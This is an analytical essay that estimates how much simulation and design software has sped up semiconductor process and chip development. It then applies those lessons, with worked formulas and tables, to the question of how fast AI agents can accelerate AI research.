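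The best version reached 1.48 GHz in the timing analysis, short of the 1.6 GHz target. Its score on a standard speed test roughly matched that of a low-end Intel processor from 2011. Verkor used an academic 7 nm design kit and did not report making a chip. The tests compared the processor with the simulator only on selected programs, which is much weaker evidence of correctness than a formal proof.

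The agent wasted effort that an experienced designer might have avoided. It once assumed that fewer lines of dependent code would make the circuit faster, even though lines of RTL describe hardware that works in parallel. It also sometimes produced a much slower processor when the specification left out a target for instructions per clock cycle. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects will still have to guide such systems.

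Later projects have attempted larger designs and better tests. *CHIA* (2026), which presents an open research framework, cites a second Verkor report of an agent that took 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) uses reconfigurable chips so that agents can test a processor on real hardware without waiting for a fab. So far, most published results come from the agents' developers, and no outside group appears to have tested these agents as thoroughly as Cheng and colleagues tested AlphaChip.

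Commercial chips are also far more demanding. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a leading-edge design costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months. Verification often accounts for more than half of the spending, because a mistake in the finished masks can cost tens of millions of dollars. They predict that agents will cut the schedule to three to six months but have not demonstrated this on a commercial product.

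Fabrication would then take up a much larger share of the schedule. Suppose design takes 27 months and the first wafers take three. If agents cut the design time to 4.5 months, the total falls from 30 months to 7.5, so a sixfold speedup in design becomes a fourfold speedup overall. Each fault that engineers discover only in the finished chip could add another three months in the fab, however quickly an agent corrects the design.

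## What computing saved across the cases

Design agents could shorten a chip's schedule only until time in the fab makes up most of it, and most of the other techniques have a similar limit. The table compares the techniques by the best effect anyone has measured or estimated, which is often narrower than the suppliers' claims.

| Case | What software calculates | Trial or labour it replaces | Physical input that remains | Best measured effect | Who measured it |
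|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical proximity correction | Shifts of mask edges | Manual correction of masks | Test masks and wafers for calibration | Better edge placement than with uncorrected layouts | Otto and colleagues, on wafers |
| Inverse lithography | The whole mask pattern | Hand-written rules for assist features | Calibration wafers, and mask writers that can draw curves | Contact holes on target over more than twice the range of focus and dose | D2S and Micron, on wafers |
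| Printing without EUV | Division of a layer among several masks | Manual splitting of layouts | Immersion scanners, deposited films, extra masks | At most a factor of 1.45 in a 4.2-fold reduction of wire pitch | Calculated from published dimensions |
| Scanner tuning | Settings of the light source and lens | Some trial exposures | Wafers to check the settings | 33% smaller line-width errors | Shao and colleagues, on wafers |
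| Mask calculation on GPUs | OPC for several focus settings | Conventional servers | A resist model fitted to wafers | 35% larger range of usable focus | NVIDIA and imec, on wafers |
| TCAD | Dopant profiles and transistor currents | Some trial wafers | Calibration measurements for each generation | 27–28% fewer trial wafers and runs, in successful cases | Japanese users, surveyed for JEITA |
| Search for etch recipes | The next recipe to try | Some etch experiments | A wafer for each recipe tried | Median cost about half that of the best engineer | Lam Research, in a simulated contest |
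| DTCO | Trial cells and circuit blocks | Some test layouts | Test chips | Sample processor block 12% faster | chipguy, reporting on a TSMC process |
| Design software | Gates, placement, wiring and proofs | Drafting and circuit boards | Measured transistors and finished chips | About 8 times as many gates per designer-year, excluding reuse | Gartner/Dataquest, an estimate |

Only the TCAD and etch rows count physical trials or their cost. The TCAD figure comes from users' memories of their successes, and the etch figure comes from a contest in which no wafers were etched. Most of the lithography rows report better print quality, which may or may not have saved a test batch. No row covers the development of a whole node.

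### Savings that the next node uses up

The saving from software is the difference between doing the same task with and without it. Comparisons between process nodes do not isolate this saving, because the difficulty of the task also changes.

Suppose a node would need 100 test batches without simulation, and simulation cuts that by 28%, to 72. If a later node would need 139 batches without simulation, the same 28% saving leaves 100, as many as the first node would have needed without simulation. If the number of batches needed without simulation rises by 15% per node, the count with simulation returns to 100 between two and three nodes later. Simulation still saves 39 batches on the later node, but the chipmaker's records show no fall.

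In the NVIDIA–imec experiment, engineers likewise gave up more than half of the speedup to make a mask that tolerated more focus error.

Intel's process development shows a similar pattern. Singh reports a 1.7-fold gain in "information turns", meaning faster feedback to engineers, from the 90 nm node to the 32 nm node. If each node had needed the same number of turns, and nothing else had limited the schedule, Intel could have cut its two-year interval between nodes to about 14 months. But it still introduced a node every two years, in 2003, 2005, 2007 and 2009. Intel may have needed more turns for each node, or it may have chosen to keep the interval and use the extra turns to improve yield. Singh does not define a turn precisely, and faster wafer handling or better measurement, rather than computing, may have produced part of the gain.

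### What a 37% saving does to speed

The 37% time saving in the 2009 ITRS roadmap was a projection for 2011, based on successful cases. If simulation removes a share s of the development time, then:

speed = 1 / (1 − s)

If simulation saves 37% of development time (s = 0.37), a project that would take 48 months without it takes about 30. A team that did nothing else could then complete 1 / 0.63, or 1.59, times as many projects in a decade. The 30% saving that users reported for 2008 gives 1.43 times as many.

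This is a one-time gain. The next project also takes 30 months, which is 1.59 times as fast as without simulation but no faster than the project before it. To speed projects up by another factor of 1.59, simulation would have to remove 37% of the remaining time, raising s to 60%. A third gain of the same size would require an s of 75%. With each gain, a larger share of the remaining time goes to things that calculation cannot replace, such as waiting for wafers in the fab.

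Users reported about the same savings to JEITA in 2002 and 2008, so simulation may have made each project faster in both years without contributing to the growth in speed between them. Users hoped the time saving would rise from 30% in 2008 to 39% in 2012. That would have increased development speed from 1.43 to 1.64 times the speed without simulation, a gain of about 3.5% a year.

Speeding up a single task also speeds up the whole schedule by less, as Amdahl's law predicts. According to a Semiconductor Engineering article promoting Synopsys' software, a machine-learning product makes TCAD calibration more than five times as fast. If calibration takes a tenth of a development schedule, a fivefold speedup makes the whole schedule 1.09 times as fast.

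### An 18-fold rise in research effort

The best-known estimate, from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), is that research effort behind Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If computing had made chip research much easier overall, one might expect the industry to have needed fewer researchers for each improvement, not more.

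They did not count people. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from around the world and divided it by the wage of highly skilled workers:

effective researchers = research spending / skilled wage

If a company spends $1 billion and the wage is $100,000, it has 10,000 effective researchers, whatever it actually bought with the money. They then define research productivity as:

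research productivity = growth rate / effective researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" treats growth in the number of transistors per chip as a constant 35% a year, so an 18-fold rise in research effort means an 18-fold fall in research productivity. Productivity therefore fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

The result depends on which research spending is counted toward Moore's law. Conglomerates such as Samsung also do research on other products, so Bloom and colleagues estimate the relevant portion from the share of a firm's patents that concern semiconductors. Their narrowest measure applies this weighting to every firm and gives an 8-fold rise, while a broad one gives 26-fold. The narrow measure gives 347-fold for Intel alone, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the company's own growth.

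Earlier versions gave other numbers, including an increase of more than 75-fold in an abstract reproduced in Wit and Wisdom of Engineer's *Report from NBER* (2017). The version in the American Economic Review (2020) keeps the 18-fold figure. All the versions report an increase, but its size varies too much between them for exact comparisons with the savings from simulation.

### Objections to the measure

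One objection is to counting every doubling of chip density as the same amount of progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense, and finds it unsurprising that a doubling from that level took, by its figure, 25 times as many researchers as a doubling in 1970. Research has become far more productive when measured by the transistors it adds per square millimetre. If density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it rose about 3 million-fold, so each effective researcher added roughly 165,000 times as many transistors per square millimetre per year at the end as at the start.

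Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their definition for convenience, and suggest that a more accurate title would be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That question is more useful for chipmakers, because their customers expect proportional improvements. Neither definition shows what caused the change.

Another difficulty is duplication. If two companies solve the same problem separately, doubling the researchers does not double the ideas. Raising the number of researchers to a power below 1 can allow for this. Bloom and colleagues test a power of 0.75 as an alternative, which counts an 18-fold rise in researchers as only an 8.7-fold rise in useful effort. They also acknowledge that missing some research from the early years would exaggerate the increase, and they included firms such as Fairchild to reduce this error.

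The choice of deflator has less effect on the direction of the trend. Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* plots the same spending data against the growth of computing power, but corrects for general inflation instead of wages. Skilled wages have usually risen faster than prices, so this correction should make the increase in research spending look larger.

The measure's most serious limitation for judging computing is that it converts all spending into researchers. If a chipmaker replaces $10 million of engineers' salaries with $10 million of servers, its number of effective researchers stays the same, although it employs fewer people. The spending data also probably omit research at independent suppliers of design software, because they cover chipmakers and equipment makers. The 18-fold figure describes the total resources that went into better chips and cannot show whether computing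 replaced labour within that total.

### The cost of developing a node

The cost of process development has risen too. In March 2011 Singh put a process research team at $0.5–1 billion and a pilot line at $1–2 billion, on top of $4 billion for a fab. In November 2025 TechInsights put research and development for a leading-edge node at close to $10 billion. It gave the figure while promoting cost-modelling software and did not list what the figure includes.

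If the combined cost of the team and the pilot line is comparable with the later figure, the cost rose 3.3- to 6.7-fold in 14 years, or 9–15% a year before adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough because pilot lines may serve more than one node and the two sources may divide costs between research and manufacturing differently.

### Finer printing was only part of the gain

Better masks also help with only one source of improvement in chips, finer pitches. In the 2010s the pitches on leading microprocessors shrank to about 0.8 times their previous size every two years. That alone would raise transistor density by 1/0.8², or 1.56-fold, but the density of logic circuits nearly doubled. The remaining factor of about 1.28 came from changes such as FinFETs, strained silicon that carries more current, and electrical contacts placed on top of the gate. On a logarithmic scale, finer pitches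 account for about 64% of the density gain.

Computing was responsible for only some of the finer pitches. Shaped light, phase-shifting masks and corrected mask patterns together let 193 nm scanners usefully print roughly twice as finely. Multiple patterning brought the total gain to more than fourfold.

A wider measure of a chip's value is its performance per watt per dollar. If all pitches shrink by a factor s while the voltage and the cost per unit of area stay the same, switching delay and energy each fall by s, and the cost per circuit falls by s². The value of the chip then rises by:

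1 / s⁴

In the late 1990s, pitches shrank to 0.62 times their previous size every two years, which gives a gain of 6.8. At the later rate of 0.8, the gain is 2.4. Multiple patterning added roughly 15% to the cost per area in each two-year generation, reducing the gain to about 2.1. Architecture, circuit design and new transistors therefore provided a growing share of the improvement in general-purpose microprocessors, and probably a larger share in specialized chips such as GPUs.

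Computing also contributed to these gains, since design software helped with the circuits and TCAD with the transistors. But dividing the gains by field does not show how much came from computing, because each field combines calculation with physical changes.

### Two readings of the same figures

A sceptic can argue that computing did little. Chipmakers had ever-faster computers for four decades, yet they needed 18 times the research effort to maintain the same rate of progress, and the share of development time that TCAD saved did not rise between the two surveys. But the work may have become so much harder that effort would have risen far more without computing.

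Both fit the data, because the data show only a ratio:

rise in effort = rise in difficulty / help from computing

The estimated rise in difficulty depends on how much computing has reduced, since 1971, the effort needed for a given task. If computing gave no help, difficulty rose 18-fold. If it cut effort by a factor of 1.59, difficulty rose 28.6-fold, and if it cut effort by a factor of 10, difficulty rose 180-fold. We cannot tell from spending figures alone which case is right.

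The same problem affects a single node. Suppose simulation saves 27% of the cost of a node that ends up costing $10 billion. The node would have cost $13.7 billion without simulation, but the $3.7 billion difference doesn't appear in any company's accounts. The company might also never have spent the $13.7 billion, because the higher cost could have led it to postpone the node or settle for larger features. ITRS's design-cost model has this weakness, since it estimates the cost of designing chips without the software when nobody would have designed them that way.

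The formula also assumes that companies spend only what the task requires, but companies choose how much research to buy, and a growing market for chips gives them reason to buy more. Computing may add to this by making each experiment more informative and therefore more worth paying for. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so fast because research effort grew so fast, which led companies to work through the available ideas sooner.

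No staff could have corrected billions of mask edges by hand, so the sceptic's case fails for mask-making at the later nodes. But this does not show that computing made process development many times faster. The available evidence supports a speedup of about 1.4 times in favourable cases, and less for a whole node.

### The counts that would settle it

Test-wafer counts per node would help show what computing saved, especially alongside the number of learning cycles, mask revisions and engineers, but the counts would still need an adjustment for difficulty. Suppose one node took 5,000 test wafers for 500 process steps and the next took 6,000 for 800. The total rose by 20%, while wafers per step fell from 10 to 7.5. Better simulation could explain the fall, but so could better equipment or a larger share of familiar steps.

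A comparison within one node would be more convincing. A chipmaker could take 40 similar process steps, give a calibrated simulator to the engineers on a random 20, and count the wafers each group used to reach the same specification. Lam's contest compared people and algorithms in roughly this way, though on a single simulated etch. Companies have little reason to withhold a useful tool from half their engineers, but they could get similar evidence by introducing it to different teams at different times.

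As another yardstick for computational lithography, Singh proposed measuring innovation by the computing cost it avoids, other things being equal. His chart has a question mark where the saving would go. Even a known figure would show only how much cheaper the calculations had become, not how many wafers or engineers they had replaced.

No chipmaker appears to have published test-wafer counts by node. The closest public figure is the 27–28% in the JEITA survey, which gives percentages for selected successes but no totals. In 2011 ITRS called for better ways to evaluate how simulation affects development time and cost. In 2013 it left its table of savings out of the roadmap because the figures still needed updating.

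## What the cases can say about automating AI research

Chipmakers use calculations in place of physical trials, but a trial in AI research is already a calculation. To test a new way of training a model, researchers train one and measure how well it performs. Automating AI research therefore mainly replaces researchers' labour, such as writing code, starting training runs, watching them for faults and deciding what to try next.

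### Experiments that already run on computers

This difference partly favours AI. Faster computers shorten a training run but not a wafer's wait in the fab. When researchers have enough compute for a full-size run, they don't need a simulator that might predict the result incorrectly.

But in AI research, unlike in chipmaking, automation and experiments compete for the same equipment. An engineer who simulates a transistor takes up no time on a scanner. AI agents, which use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, run on the same kind of chips as the experiments, so any research computing a company gives them is taken from experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes a July 2026 statement by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that the share of research computing going to its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in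 six months.

Agents can choose better training runs, but each run still uses computing power. In this respect, they are more like the algorithms in Lam's etch contest than like TCAD.

### Predicting large training runs from small ones

TCAD's closest counterpart is the small training run. AI companies can't test every idea on a full-size model, so they test it on small ones and extrapolate. They often use a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error (its loss) to the computing C used to train it:

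loss = E + a / C^b

E is the error that no amount of computing removes. Researchers find E, a and b by fitting the formula to small runs, much as engineers calibrate a process simulator on test wafers. The fit can also go wrong in the same way. Suppose researchers train models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing, and two versions of the formula fit the results about equally well:

| Computing | E = 1.5, remainder falls 20% per tenfold increase | E = 2.0, remainder falls 30% per tenfold increase |
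|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 100 | 2.46 | 2.49 |
| 100,000 | 1.99 | 2.17 |

The versions differ by 0.03 at the largest size measured and by 0.18 at a size 1,000 times larger. If repeated small runs vary by 0.03, researchers can't tell which version to trust.

Cunningham and colleagues report that scores on a broad index of AI capability have risen almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training computing, over many orders of magnitude. The value of a particular technique seems harder to predict than this overall trend. They cite a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, which found that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year in small runs and 2.5 a year at the largest scale. Over three years, those rates give gains of 3.4 and 15.6, so a company that judged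 its new methods only by small runs would have missed most of their value.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with this formula, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T the training computing:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If A is 10 and T is 5, capability is 25. Doubling A leaves capability at 25, because the company lacks the computing to use better algorithms. Doubling T raises it to 100. In that case, agents could invent excellent methods that showed no benefit until someone built a larger computer.

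Gundlach's figures average over many techniques and don't compare forecasts with results, so they don't show how often companies pick the wrong technique. There is even less evidence about reinforcement learning, which is now an important part of training. Cunningham and colleagues note that its scaling laws remain largely unpublished.

AI companies also use much of their computing for trials. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs. The other 90% went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

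### More researchers, the same computers

Agents can make research labour plentiful much faster than companies can add computing. How much this helps depends on how easily labour can substitute for experiments. Economists often describe substitution with this formula:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is computing for experiments and L is labour, all relative to a starting value of 1. The elasticity of substitution between K and L is 1/(1 − ρ). When it is high, researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder about the ones they run, but when it is low, extra ideas mostly can't be tested until more computing is available.

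Suppose K stays at 1 and L rises to 10. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and output is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or 4.3. The gap widens as labour grows:

| Labour | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 30 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | No limit |

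At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a program in which only half of the running time can speed up.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If companies responded by buying far more computing per employee, computing and labor must be good substitutes. The estimate was 2.58.

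They then counted experiments instead of raw computing, because an experiment near the frontier needs more computing as the largest models grow. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. The elasticity cannot be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same purchases can support both answers, as a simplified example shows. Suppose computing becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by buying 100 times as much per researcher. The elasticity is log 100 / log 10, or 2. Now suppose a frontier training run also needs 1,000 times as much computing as before. Each run then costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and the company can afford only a tenth as many per researcher. If we count these runs as the experiments and measure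 in experiments instead of computing, the elasticity is log 10 / log 100, or 0.5.

The data are not enough to tell which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They also had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed over time, rather than just differing from a third by a constant factor, it could distort both results, especially the one based on experiments. The later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing went to experiments suggests that outsiders know this ratio poorly.

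If a test at a thousandth of full size accurately predicts the full-size result, a company can run 1,000 useful experiments with the computing needed for one full-size run. Agents that improved such predictions would ease the computing constraint as well as add labour.

### How much research agents do

Most figures on AI research automation come from AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. At that point the company had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

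The same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

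In November, OpenAI published newer figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate.

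OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If output follows the substitution formula, weighted so that those two losses reduce output equally, losing the agents would cut output by 18 to 21%, whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2. That would mean agents make teams about 1.2 to 1.3 times as productive. This is a rough inference from hypothetical questions, but the gain is far smaller than the growth in agent use might suggest.

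People still supplied most of the important ideas. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea behind the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

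Two outside tests looked directly at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may favour their own approach.

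Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, measured performance instead of relying on authors' judgement. They asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. This early version of the test used only one technique for comparison, so it can't show how agents would do across the field.

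### A near-doubling at Anthropic

In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of the overall pace of progress, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff had spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the study found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR considered 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible.

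The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4.

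METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that METR did not think these factors could have sustained it.

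This is more direct evidence of acceleration than any of the chipmaking cases offer, but outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index also covers tasks that are easy to score, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" (statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

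Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the earlier rate that plausibly comes from AI. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### How strong the feedback is

A doubling in speed need not lead to another. TCAD made projects faster, but users reported about the same saving in 2008 as in 2002. AI research would keep accelerating by itself only if each better model sped up research enough to produce a still larger improvement.

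Cunningham and colleagues express this condition as a product:

return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from algorithms > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They estimate the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. For the last factor they use 6.5, and they define capability so that its logarithm rises by about one unit for each point on the Epoch index. The middle factor must then exceed 1 / 6.5, or 0.15, which means that each additional index point must raise research effort by at least 15%.

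To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had given no benefit, productivity would have grown by a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%. That falls short of the threshold even using the fourfold estimate, which the team thinks is probably too high.

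A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. At 9% per point, the product is about 0.56, so a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to enough extra research to improve them by another 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on. The total approaches 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%. If the product were 1 or more, the total would grow without limit. The benefit per point has been rising, so Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that acceleration could soon become self-sustaining. Their estimate dates from September, before METR's assessment.

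### Better chips for AI

AI can also improve the chips it runs on. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of AI self-improvement on a Chinese news site, relays OpenAI's claim that AI improved the power, performance and area of a chip design by up to about 14%. It adds that people and engineering checks still play the leading role. Google uses AlphaChip in a similar way, though older placement methods may work just as well.

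Even if the full 14% became extra computing capacity, it would add little compared with making more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, capacity rises by 14% in about six weeks.

The gain also comes late. Even if agents cut the design time to 4.5 months, a single fault that requires new masks and wafers would delay volume production until nearly a year after the design began. Improving the manufacturing process takes longer because it requires many learning cycles, and making many more chips requires new factories and scanners. The chips then need data centres, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

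Such delays matter because the speed of a feedback loop depends on how often each round happens as well as how large each improvement is. A hardware loop that yields a 50% improvement every two years grows by 22% a year, while a software loop that yields 10% every three months grows by 46% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a fixed lag of a few years would delay rapid technological progress but not cancel it. That is true of a single large increase in research effort, but when each round has to wait for the last, the lag recurs every round and also slows the loop.

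Better AI models also lead to more computing by earning more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues say this is clearly happening within companies already, though they expect the wider economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

### Where AI could outpace chipmaking

One reason to expect faster progress in AI research than in chipmaking is that AI experiments don't need a fab, so a company can begin the next one as soon as the last one ends. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in this conclusion. But large experiments still have to wait for chips. OpenAI calls computing a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink, and if Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate is right, computing would be a severe bottleneck.

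Agents can also spread to more kinds of work than TCAD could. If people still do 20% of the work, Amdahl's law limits research to five times its original speed, but the limit rises to ten times if agents take over half of that 20%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this shrinking human share but leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training. The remaining work may also be the hardest to automate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become Anthropic's bottleneck as Claude writes more code.

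The acceleration at Anthropic could also be a spurt, if agents can improve only some parts of training or if those parts are already near their limits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that low-level code already running at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed can only become twice as fast. But they note that other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude, and progress in one area may help agents with the next.

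Chip research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 but produced only a steady rate of progress, which supports those who expect AI to meet similar bottlenecks. But that rise averaged just 7% a year, while Infobae reports that agent use per researcher at OpenAI rose 11-fold between May and October 2026. An hour of agent time is worth much less than an hour of a researcher's, and agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Even so, AI companies can add research effort far faster than chipmakers could.

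They can't keep adding agent labour at that pace, however. Much of the recent growth probably came from giving agents a larger share of the available chips, and that share can't exceed 100%. Once it stops rising, growth in agent labour depends on the supply of chips and how much computing each agent needs. If computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and the computing needed per agent falls threefold a year, agent labour would grow about tenfold a year. That would greatly speed up research if the elasticity is 2, but if it is 0.5, research would soon be held back by the number of experiments, which also depends on the supply of chips.
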